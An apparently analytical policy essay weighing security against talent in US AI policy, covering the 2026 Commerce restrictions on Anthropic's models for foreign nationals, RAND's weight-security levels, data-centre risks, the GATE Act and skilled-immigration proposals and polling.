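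Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and they worked with several agencies for almost three weeks. The restriction on staff ended before the wider one. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the new terms: Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved institutions, their foreign employees, or "Anthropic's foreign national employees". Lutnick could change the list of institutions at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

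The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for the next four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for the safer one. This suggests officials were mainly worried about what the public could do with Fable 5. The quoted exemption also covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees, including Chinese citizens. Officials who saw those employees as the main danger would be very unlikely to have restored their access so early and without exclusions.

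The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

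Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. None of the listed commitments concerned hiring or screening foreign researchers.

The episode is good evidence that officials who urgently wanted a model withdrawn would cut foreign researchers off from it within hours and make no separate arrangement for them, but poor evidence that they would do the same for a year. They restored the staff's access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the whole restriction, which covered two models, lasted eighteen days. That is too short to tell whether a lasting ban would drive researchers abroad. Nobody had alleged theft by staff, so we also can't tell from this case whether excluding them prevents theft.

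### Earlier proposals to exclude foreign staff

Other labs had reason to suspect that the restriction on employees was deliberate. Just Security cites a report by The Information, *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from access to frontier models. Industry resistance reportedly kept the idea out of the June executive order. The report appeared after Lutnick's letter had revived fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent.

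OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, addressed those fears in a message to staff that weekend. According to The Information, as retold in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Kwon said the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said that much about the action against Anthropic remained unclear.

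The claim about the earlier proposal comes from one outlet's reporting. Neither retelling names the officials who suggested it or explains whether it would have covered every foreign person or only some nationalities, and whether a licence could have restored access. The final text of the executive order has no such ban, which is consistent with the claim but also with a proposal that never got far. Kwon's message is stronger evidence that OpenAI lobbied for open hiring than that the government came close to ending it.

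Some people outside the labs thought a general rule would be ruinous. On the night of the letter, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that applying the restriction to every company might effectively outlaw frontier model development, because so many foreigners work on it. A security executive quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could break up teams and slow the repair of software flaws. Licences could soften the effect Albergotti feared, but only as fast as officials processed them.

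The end of the controls did not settle who may use new models. On 1 July Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards that would clarify who could have access to advanced models in the United States and abroad.

### Was the order lawful?

There was little doubt that Commerce had the power to send "is informed" letters. The lawyer Brian Egan, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, noted that the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters dealt with specific buyers, but the Anthropic order covered every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States, and Egan called that breadth unprecedented.

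Lutnick cited two powers for the order. The first lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, which fits badly with an order that also covered Canadians. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power before. Egan, who wrote before the text was public, had assumed that Lutnick relied on a different power, concerning weapons of mass destruction.

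A harder problem for the government is whether using a model counts as a release of technology. Fable 5 users receive answers but not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export when it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

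The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build, say, cyberattack software. That argument could justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

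Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Egan also asked why the department had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. Sacks denied any connection. Egan urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to resolve it, so that other developers could tell whether their models risked the same treatment. A congressional letter to Lutnick, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) on 18 June, likewise said that the action raised questions for the wider AI industry.

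Most of these objections would help customers more than foreign researchers. An engineer who works directly with model weights receives the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review says this is probably a release. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control law. A control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would restrict employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warns that it might bar some of the people needed to repair a dangerous model and, in the long run, make it very hard for American labs to recruit abroad.

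Biden's officials had mostly avoided that outcome. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the State Department and the White House, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that they generally exempted new controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on business in the United States. However, an administration that wanted to repeat Lutnick's order on safer legal ground would have reason to drop the restriction on customers and keep the one on foreign staff.

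## The case for putting protection first

Lutnick's order was an emergency response to a jailbreak. People who want a lasting policy of putting protection first worry mostly about theft, and their first argument is that copying a model costs much less than building one.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run the copy.

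Cost estimates in the billions cover more than a single training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use that scale for the advantages a developer builds up over years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reaches $10 billion in a hypothetical case by including the price of the computing cluster. A thief doesn't get the cluster, so the larger sums overstate what one stolen file is worth.

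A company also can't recall a stolen model or see what the thief does with it, whereas it can replace a stolen password. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. Once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies is pointless.

This permanence matters more for misuse than for business. Customers will soon want something newer than a stolen model, but a model that can find weaknesses in software doesn't lose that ability when a better one comes out. Its owner can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious customers, but a thief can run it without either safeguard.

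Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the theft of unreleased models would be the most serious loss. Writing in The Cipher Brief before the AI Action Plan of July 2025, they expected China to use stolen models for military and cyber operations, and noted that its armed forces already used American open models. Chinese developers could also distil a stolen model into smaller ones and sell them below American prices. A stolen model built to automate AI research could help them develop its successors, so China would keep benefiting after the model became obsolete.

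Covino and Delaney also argued that America's lead was fragile, citing estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind. One theft can wipe out a lead that narrow, but the thief also has less to gain.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report set out five levels of security for model weights, each matched to one of five classes of attacker. A lab reaches a level when its defences would probably stop attackers of the matching class. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same attacker classes to work out what a lab would need at each level to protect algorithmic insights.

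| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it takes to protect algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Classified data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, supplier checks |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
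| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | The same kinds of measures, with information divided up more strictly |

An insider acting alone belongs to the third class. If a foreign intelligence service is helping the insider, the lab probably needs one of the top two levels.

The levels rest more on expert judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 report, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies. Its scores for what each class of attacker could do are rough averages of the interviewees' opinions, and some of them disagreed sharply.

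To protect its model weights at level 5, a lab would have to keep them on a completely isolated network, inspect devices routinely and have the key hardware formally verified. A former Mossad cyber operative told Harris and Harris that this would be "really hard". A lab that sells access to a model also has to keep it online at all hours, which limits how far it can isolate the weights.

A lab that wants to protect its insights must first protect its weights, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them. The two don't need the same level of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

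The study identified 44 routes by which insights could reach an outsider, some technical and others through the organisation or its people. The experts consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many such leaks involve only careless talk, which better network defences wouldn't prevent.

The main proposed remedy is to divide up information so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer devices hold it. At a lab that did this strictly, the person who designs the data filtering might never learn how a colleague had changed the architecture. A spy who recruited either of them would get only part of the method. But neither researcher could easily notice if the filtering and the new architecture worked badly together.

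Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate what it would take to protect a given secret from a given attacker. They don't recommend a level for any particular insight, leaving others to decide whether protecting it is worth the effort. Harris and Harris believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every task, would almost certainly need level 5.

### Where the labs are thought to stand

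Published opinions differ widely on how secure AI labs are now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower security levels, and they expect that an ordinary company could reach level 3. If they are right, a typical lab could probably keep out opportunists, and perhaps criminals, but not a determined state.

Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, are much more alarmed. After spending a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and that the United States should assume Beijing already knew all the labs' algorithmic secrets. One researcher described a running joke that the lab where he or she worked was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on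 everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher described serious security flaws that colleagues had reported and managers had left unfixed for months.

Most of these witnesses are unnamed, and the brothers published their report with long passages blacked out, so outsiders can check little of it. They wrote it in April 2025 and acknowledged even then that most labs had improved somewhat over the previous year. The NSA's statement of December 2026 supports their claim that foreign intelligence services are targeting the labs, but it is not evidence that those services have taken everything.

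The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. If labs are at level 2 or 3, a capable state could get in whenever it made the effort, and Harris and Harris infer from this that China has done so. The weakest part of their case is the further inference that China has "all" the secrets. To show how valuable a short idea can be, they point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its training more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques. But DeepSeek developed those techniques itself and then published them, and American security can't stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas of their own.

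Nobody in this debate claims that labs could now withstand a top-priority state operation. RAND said in 2024 that sufficient security would take much more investment than labs were on course to make. Covino and Delaney reported that some experts thought no company could use the products then on sale to defend an internet-connected system against a state.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where Covino and Delaney worked, argues that labs spend less on security than the public would want because much of the harm from losing a model falls on the country and on other companies. A former OpenAI researcher, who said it was a guess, told Harris and Harris that executives expected little punishment for bad security, while a lab that slowed down to fix it could lose the race. Either explanation is a reason for the government to pay for security or require it, since labs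 can't be expected to do enough by themselves.

### Data centres and their suppliers

By June 2026 investors had put more than $500 billion into new AI data centres in the United States, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues for acting now because security is simpler and cheaper to build into a new site than to add later. Drawing on interviews or consultations with 21 specialists, it concludes that the sites were not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states.

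Harris and Harris toured a large data centre in November 2024 with former special forces soldiers. One of the soldiers estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of such a site. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security said, "A year? Six months at least." The brothers, who withheld the method of attack, conclude that an enemy with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than half a year.

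This striking claim rests on only one visit, one attacker's estimate and one defender's guess. It also leaves open whether China would risk an open attack on American soil outside a war. The claim is less frightening because, according to the report, one of the soldiers thought simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, relayed the authors' statement that the uncensored version had circulated in the Trump White House.

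Harris and Harris's concern about suppliers is easier to assess. They say that most transformer substations, which feed power to data centres, contain Chinese-made parts. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor and manage servers, and they expect Chinese agents to target it. A hostile supplier could tamper with a part or deliver it late. They predict that Chinese manufacturers will quietly supply Chinese data centres first and that American buyers will blame the delays on high demand.

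A former intelligence official said that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to its final installation, which no one can do soon. For attacks on the sites themselves, a more modest proposal is that investigators should be able to tell who was responsible, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate.

| Proposal | Who makes it | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
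| Additions that block the cheapest attacks | Harris and Harris | Simple and cheap |
| Small test builds, starting with one to eight chips, for testers to attack | Harris and Harris | Quick to set up, though some would fail |
| A new, fully secure data centre of about a gigawatt | Harris and Harris | Years to obtain essential equipment |
| American production of server-management chips, transformers and cooling parts | Harris and Harris | Expensive, and takes years |
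| A security standard for AI data centres, introduced in stages | IAPS | No price given |
| Government research on hardware security | IAPS | Two new programme managers at the defence research agency DARPA, plus grants and prizes |
| A map of Chinese-made parts, then a shift to other suppliers | IAPS | No price given |

The missing prices matter because the construction boom is so large. On a $500 billion build-out, each additional 1% spent on security would cost $5 billion. Harris and Harris argue that money spent on AI infrastructure would not be wasted even if superintelligence were decades away, since customers would still use the extra chips and power. That argument holds for computing capacity, but it hardly applies to the measures that keep a site isolated.

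### Technical security or limits on staff

Those who would put protection first disagree about whether a researcher's citizenship should matter.

IAPS and RAND concentrate on technical security and government help. IAPS wants companies and agencies to share information about breaches and near misses, and notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a breach in 2023. Covino and Delaney wanted intelligence agencies to warn labs about threats and a single federal agency to take the lead. NSPM-11 has since offered labs such warnings on a voluntary basis. None of these recommendations would limit jobs by nationality. The two organisations' agreement is not fully independent, because Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both RAND's report on insights and IAPS's report on data centres.

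RAND's upper levels could still exclude foreign researchers in practice. They call for vetting to government standards, and officials may be unable to check the background of someone who grew up in China, even if that person has done nothing wrong.

Harris and Harris take a position between the two camps. They say that China's Ministry of State Security targets people of Chinese descent as a matter of national policy, pressuring them through relatives and property in China. A senior researcher at one frontier lab told them that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris accept that there is a direct trade-off between security and the depth of technical talent.

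Harris and Harris would still let labs recruit abroad, but under much closer supervision. Investigators would check where researchers have travelled and where their relatives live, and security staff would monitor their communications and might inspect their personal phones and laptops. Labs could dismiss anyone who failed the checks. Harris and Harris also want the government to expand Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners, and to build a faster clearance process that draws on more data. They expect parts of the plan to run into constitutional problems.

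Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee go further, at least for the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act, would work as follows:

- Laboratories could not admit citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and would have to cut off those who already had access.
- Permanent residents and US citizens would be exempt.
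- The energy secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI counterintelligence official, by certifying that the benefits of admitting that person outweighed the risks.
- Congress would receive the reasons for each waiver within 30 days.

Paul Dabbar, an Energy Department under-secretary in Trump's first term, had recommended much the same arrangement to a Senate committee, the South China Morning Post reported. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals without waiting for Congress, according to Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). They worried about the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in scientific research at the laboratories. MeriTalk reported their argument that vetting might miss ties to the Communist Party and that even a scientist without such ties could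 "be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they learned.

Lee and Cotton wrote to the energy secretary again in June. Their letter, in Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), cites the department's own figures for Chinese nationals at the laboratories in the 2025 financial year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. They add that Chinese law requires every citizen, wherever they live, to help the intelligence services on demand.

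The letter does not identify a thief, despite the title of Lee's announcement. Its figures show how many Chinese nationals had access, not how many misused it. They also don't count permanent residents separately, so the bill might remove far fewer people than the totals imply. Lee said Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the Senate bill. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported that Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August 2026 that would also cover all 17 laboratories.

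The GATE Act would not apply to private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The nearest equivalent for them is a letter that Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent to nine AI companies in April 2026, which appears in Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many of them had access to model weights, and which roles, if any, were closed to them, but did not call for any role to be closed. Their account of Chinese pressure on researchers comes from an April 2025 report, evidently the Harrises', so it is not independent evidence of that pressure.

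Advocacy groups were blunter in October, describing foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google as a threat to national security, given the lack of federal oversight (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, Fox News). Earlier that month, the FBI had arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). A ban modelled on the GATE Act would not have applied to him, because Saudi Arabia isn't one of the five countries the Act covers.

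Citizenship is also a poor measure of who is vulnerable to coercion. If Harris and Harris are right, researchers are vulnerable when they have parents or property in China, and a naturalised American may have both. The GATE Act would exempt that person and green card holders, but bar a Chinese citizen whose whole family had moved to California. Its supporters could reply that passports are easier to check than family ties, and that a crude rule is better than none. That reply works better for a nuclear weapons laboratory, which can find American replacements for some of its visitors, than for an AI company whose best researchers may be Chinese citizens.

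### The cost to research

The main objection to putting protection first is that strict security slows research and drives researchers away, and so does as much harm as the theft it is meant to prevent. Harris and Harris accept much of this. They write that falling behind China is "just as bad" whether the cause is stolen secrets or security rules that hold American researchers back, and that thorough staff checks frustrate researchers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand raised the problem after the Anthropic order, when she asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who posed no real risk (Fortune, 2026).

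One argument for putting protection first is that speed is worth little if the results leak. Harris and Harris say that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". But their argument depends on their belief that China already gets nearly everything. If China gets only some of the labs' work, and late, the United States still has a lead and could lose it by slowing down.

Labs can choose security measures that place little burden on researchers, such as interfaces that make model weights harder to copy and the first two of RAND's security levels for insights. Harris and Harris want the private sector, perhaps with public subsidies, to develop tools that make high-security research less tedious, and they thought workable prototypes were possible within a year.

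This answer gets weaker at the higher levels. No software can make up for a ban on discussing work with colleagues or on travelling to see family, and RAND associates such bans with stopping a capable state. A lab can put off the problem by reserving them for a few secrets, but the people who know those secrets are likely to be the researchers it most needs to keep.

Just Security proposes vetting foreign staff according to the risk they pose, so that labs could keep hiring from abroad. The senators who wrote in January doubt that vetting can identify the people who pose a threat. If they are right, their own bill has the same weakness, because officials would have to vet every scientist who applied for a waiver.

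## The case for putting talent first

People who would put talent first point out that a stolen model is usually out of date within months, while the researchers who built it go on to build better ones. If one of them leaves for a rival, the old employer loses that future work and the rival gains it. Replacements are hard to find because few people have comparable skill.

The size of this talent pool depends on who is counted. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* collects estimates of the American AI workforce that range from about 40,000 to 285,000 people. The argument mostly concerns a much smaller group at the top. Kraus cites their pay as evidence of their value. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly courted one Australian researcher with a package potentially worth over $1 billion across six years. Such pay is good evidence that these people are scarce, but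 weaker evidence of what the country would lose if they left, since many of the companies bidding against Meta are also American.

Kraus also cites DeepSeek, which did well with fairly modest computing resources, arguably because its researchers were so good. The example supports the view that people matter more than equipment. But American visas can attract only Chinese researchers who want to leave, and more now choose to stay.

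Supporters also draw on history. The main case in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech who had advised the US government during the Second World War. Officials falsely accused him of spying and expelled him in 1955, and he went on to found China's missile and space programmes. His expulsion, a security measure, gave a rival the expertise that officials wanted to protect.

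A second case is weaker. Jeremy Neufeld, who directs immigration policy at IFP, told a congressional committee about Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who trained at Caltech and MIT and went home because he could not get a green card. Arikan's polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, later helped the Chinese company Huawei lead in 5G. Neufeld (2026) argues in *Keeping our Promises* that Arikan would have become an American under the system that admitted the mRNA pioneer Katalin Karikó in 1985. But Arikan also finished his doctorate in 1985 and was back in Turkey by 1987, before Congress capped the H-1B. He also published his codes, so Huawei could have used them wherever he lived.

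### What supporters want

The most modest proposal comes from Kraus, who wants the administration to make AI talent an explicit aim of immigration policy. David Sacks had ruled this out for his own staff, saying that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy". Kraus thinks this neglect explains rules such as the wage-weighted H-1B lottery. Because the lottery ranks pay within each occupation, a well-paid event planner can outrank a young AI engineer. IFP estimated that the rule would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3%.

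IFP has the most detailed plan. Neufeld wants the government to seek out exceptional scientists itself, as it did after the Second World War when Project Paperclip brought German rocket engineers to America. rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists* sets out his proposal for an Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department:

1. Research centres and defence laboratories would help to identify the foreign scientists most likely to contribute, and officials would screen them for security risks.
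2. Recruiters would approach the chosen few and help them find jobs, housing and schools.
3. The office could award 80 green cards a year to these scientists, with more for their families.

Eighty is very few compared with the roughly 120,000 employment-based green cards the government issues each year, fewer than half of which go to the workers themselves. The plan therefore depends on officials picking the right people. Neufeld accepts that nobody yet knows which methods would persuade top scientists to move, and wants the office to experiment.

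Some of this could start without Congress. The Defense Department has 100 special H-1B places for joint research projects and has recently used only about 30% of them. It could also write letters supporting a scientist's application for an O-1 visa, or for a national interest waiver, which lets someone seek a green card without an employer's sponsorship.

In a submission for the AI Action Plan, IFP (2025) proposed helping a wider group of AI workers, including through faster processing and clearer standards for existing visas. It also proposed that the Defense Department build a data centre at the fourth of RAND's five security levels. IFP evidently sees no need to choose between recruiting people and protecting models.

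Neufeld would also change how the government selects immigrants. He cites simulations in which awarding H-1Bs to the best-paid applicants raised the programme's economic value by 88% over ten years, without any extra visas. Pay is easy to check and hard to fake, but it's a poor guide to whether a 23-year-old will become outstanding. IFP's *The Talent Scout State* (2024) criticises the present system for favouring people well into their careers over young people with high potential, and ranking by pay could make that worse.

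He also proposes a conditional green card for vetted people from allied countries who work in critical fields. It would cover the Five Eyes intelligence partners, the Quad (which includes India) and some NATO members. This would be easier to defend on security grounds than a general expansion, but it leaves out China, where many of America's AI researchers began their education.

*Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that the United States gains more from educating Chinese students than China does. Many stay for their most productive years, and even those who leave have spent years working in American laboratories and teaching American undergraduates. Contact also lets American scientists see what their Chinese colleagues are working on.

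The institute lists 15 ways America has benefited but makes no matching estimate of China's gains, so it hasn't shown which country gained more. Its evidence also covers science and engineering as a whole. The institute would keep education and basic research open by default and put extra controls on sensitive areas, including "military-relevant AI applications". It doesn't say whether that phrase covers a frontier lab's general-purpose models, which is the most important question for AI.

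Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, wants to weaken rivals as well as strengthen America. He regrets that Western governments refused visas to most of the 100,000 or more IT specialists who left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because many have gone back. He would give green cards to foreigners who earn STEM doctorates at American universities, as the National Security Commission on AI recommended, and ban US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. Alone among the supporters, he thinks officials might have to reconsider methods like the wartime plot to kill the German physicist Werner Heisenberg if a rival were clearly winning the race to artificial general intelligence.

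In its *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, recommends lifting green card caps for "exceptional" people if necessary, alongside a large effort to retrain Americans.

| Proposal | Who makes it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations with a simpler green card process | IFP | Administration |
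| Let AI researchers renew visas without leaving the country | IFP | Administration |
| Fill the Defense Department's unused H-1B places | IFP, Neufeld | Administration |
| Reissue green cards left unused in past years | IFP | IFP asks the administration, but Congress authorised earlier reissues |
| Office of Talent Assessment with 80 green cards a year | Neufeld | Congress |
| Conditional green cards for vetted allied nationals | Neufeld | Congress |
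| Extra green cards for the highest-paid applicants | Neufeld | Congress |
| Green cards for foreigners with American STEM doctorates | Rehman | Congress |
| No green card caps for exceptional people | SCSP | Congress |
| Ban on US citizens working for Chinese AI companies | Rehman | President, by executive order |

Nearly all the proposals that would admit the most people need Congress. The administration can remove delays by itself, but it can also add obstacles, and it has recently done so. In July 2026, DHS published a final rule that caps student stays at four years, effective 15 September, according to McKenzie and Taylor (2026) in *FYI science policy news*.

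In October DHS also proposed fees for Optional Practical Training (OPT), the work permission that follows a degree. A university would pay $70,000 the first time it recommended a student and $30,000 for each later recommendation, or $100,000 for a typical STEM graduate who used all three years. IFP's Connor O'Brien expects the fees to "essentially destroy" the programme (O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*). More college-educated professionals start work in the United States through OPT each year than through any other work visa programme, including the H-1B. Neufeld quotes a scientist who describes graduate school as the country's talent recruitment programme.

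### The espionage objection

A country that recruits more researchers from China may also recruit more spies. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of them might steal trade secrets, but thinks labs can manage this risk through better cybersecurity and vetting, perhaps with government help. He adds that China is already close behind, which limits what it could gain from copying.

Security measures work against more kinds of thief than visa limits do. Refusing a visa doesn't stop a hacker in Shanghai or an American employee who sells files, and it doesn't affect foreign researchers already inside the labs. But Kraus's answer relies on defences that labs don't yet have and on vetting that the senators behind the GATE Act distrust.

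His point about China being close behind is less convincing. A small gap limits what China could learn from current methods, but the new recruits are meant to develop new ones, which would also be worth stealing.

The talent-first argument also creates a problem. If the most valuable knowledge is in researchers' heads, someone who spends three years at a frontier lab and then moves home to Beijing may give China more than a spy who steals files. Supporters answer that most people stay. The Quincy Institute cites government data showing that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. But that figure can't rule out the loss of a few exceptional people, who matter most under the talent-first argument.

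By the same reasoning, a green card is partly a security measure. Rehman would also bring over the families of the most valuable recruits, so that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could not threaten them. This deals with pressure on relatives more directly than a ban based on citizenship does.

Supporters disagree about how suspicious to be of foreign-born scientists. Rehman would put every Chinese-born or Russian-born AI scientist through a "draconian" naturalisation and clearance process. The Quincy Institute says nationality should never be the only test. Neufeld thinks the government can choose low-risk recruits and wants some counterintelligence staff on hand, but he warns that a "culture of suspicion" would put people off. A process as harsh as Rehman's could easily deter the scientists he wants to attract.

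### American jobs

Many opponents of skilled immigration care more about wages than espionage. The Center for Immigration Studies and similar groups say Optional Practical Training lowers Americans' pay, according to *Trump threatening international students and new bill could help stop him*, from Rep. Liccardo's office. Opposition to the H-1B comes from both parties. Scott Colom, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Mississippi in November 2026, questioned at his first town hall after the election why technology companies recruit abroad (Mullick, 2026, *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress*). Since 2007, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Dick Durbin have promoted a bill to tighten the programme.

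The Hoover Institution's September 2026 paper *Does High-Skilled Immigration Reduce Opportunities for US Workers?* concludes that skilled immigrants compete with some Americans, but that most Americans come out ahead and wages tend to rise. O'Brien cites an estimate that skilled immigrants accounted for about a third of American innovation between 1990 and 2016, mostly because they made their American-born colleagues more productive.

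These are averages, so some programmers may still lose their jobs. They also describe the labour market before AI began to threaten white-collar work. If companies need fewer programmers, hiring another foreign one may no longer create work for others. Mullick reports that this worry is now hardening opinion against the H-1B.

The objection applies much less to the researchers this argument is mainly about, because a lab that offers someone tens of millions of dollars is not looking for cheap labour. Neufeld partly agrees with the H-1B's critics. He says outsourcing companies exploit the lottery to bring in workers with middling skills and pay, and he would give those visas to the highest earners instead. Kraus concedes that the US must still choose between leading in AI and giving Americans a larger share of the jobs in what may be a smaller AI industry, and he favours leading.

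### Training Americans instead

Colom wants companies to train Americans for these jobs. This is attractive to people worried about security because an American researcher needs no visa, the deemed-export rule doesn't apply, and officials can check the background of someone who grew up in the United States far more easily than that of someone who grew up in China.

Rehman supports better schools and more investment in science teaching, but expects the results to take years, if not decades. A child who benefits from a better maths course in 2027 might finish a doctorate in the 2040s. Retraining adults is faster but is unlikely to produce many leading researchers. EIG reports that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related subjects in the United States are foreign, so shutting them out would empty many departments long before Americans could fill the places. Neufeld adds that a country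 with 4% of the world's population will produce only a small fraction of its best minds, however good its schools are.

The delay is a reason to start training now and to keep recruiting, and SCSP, Rehman and the Quincy Institute all want both. The Quincy Institute argues that foreign doctoral students also help train Americans by teaching many undergraduate classes. It sees little sign that the government is spending enough to replace them.

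Rivals could still recruit from an all-American workforce. Rehman wants to stop US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies because a high salary can tempt them too.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Kraus believes voters would accept a policy of recruiting AI researchers, citing two Pew surveys. For later polls, the table below draws on New Ulm Journal's *More Americans think companies benefit from legal immigration* (2025), Public Pulse's *Visas for Immigrant Workers*, Rasmussen Reports' *Support for H-1B Program Remains High* and Semafor's *Americans’ support for immigration falls from record high, poll finds*. The dates and sample for the last poll come from Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026).

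| Poll | People asked | Subject or wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2018 | US adults | "encouraging highly skilled people to immigrate and work in the U.S." | 78% support |
| Pew, 2024 | Trump and Harris supporters | "legally admitting more high-skilled immigrants" | 71% and 87% in favour |
| AP-NORC, September 2025 | US adults | Whether it is a "major benefit" that companies get skilled immigrants' expertise | 51% yes, up from 41% in March 2024 |
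| Surveys from 2025 | Registered voters | The H-1B programme; more H-1B visas for skilled workers | 70% support; 59% in favour |
| Rasmussen, 3–4 and 7 June 2026 | 1,107 likely voters | The H-1B programme | 62% approve, 25% disapprove |
| Gallup, 1–15 June 2026 | 1,001 adults | Whether immigration in general is a good thing | 73% yes, down from 79% in 2025 |

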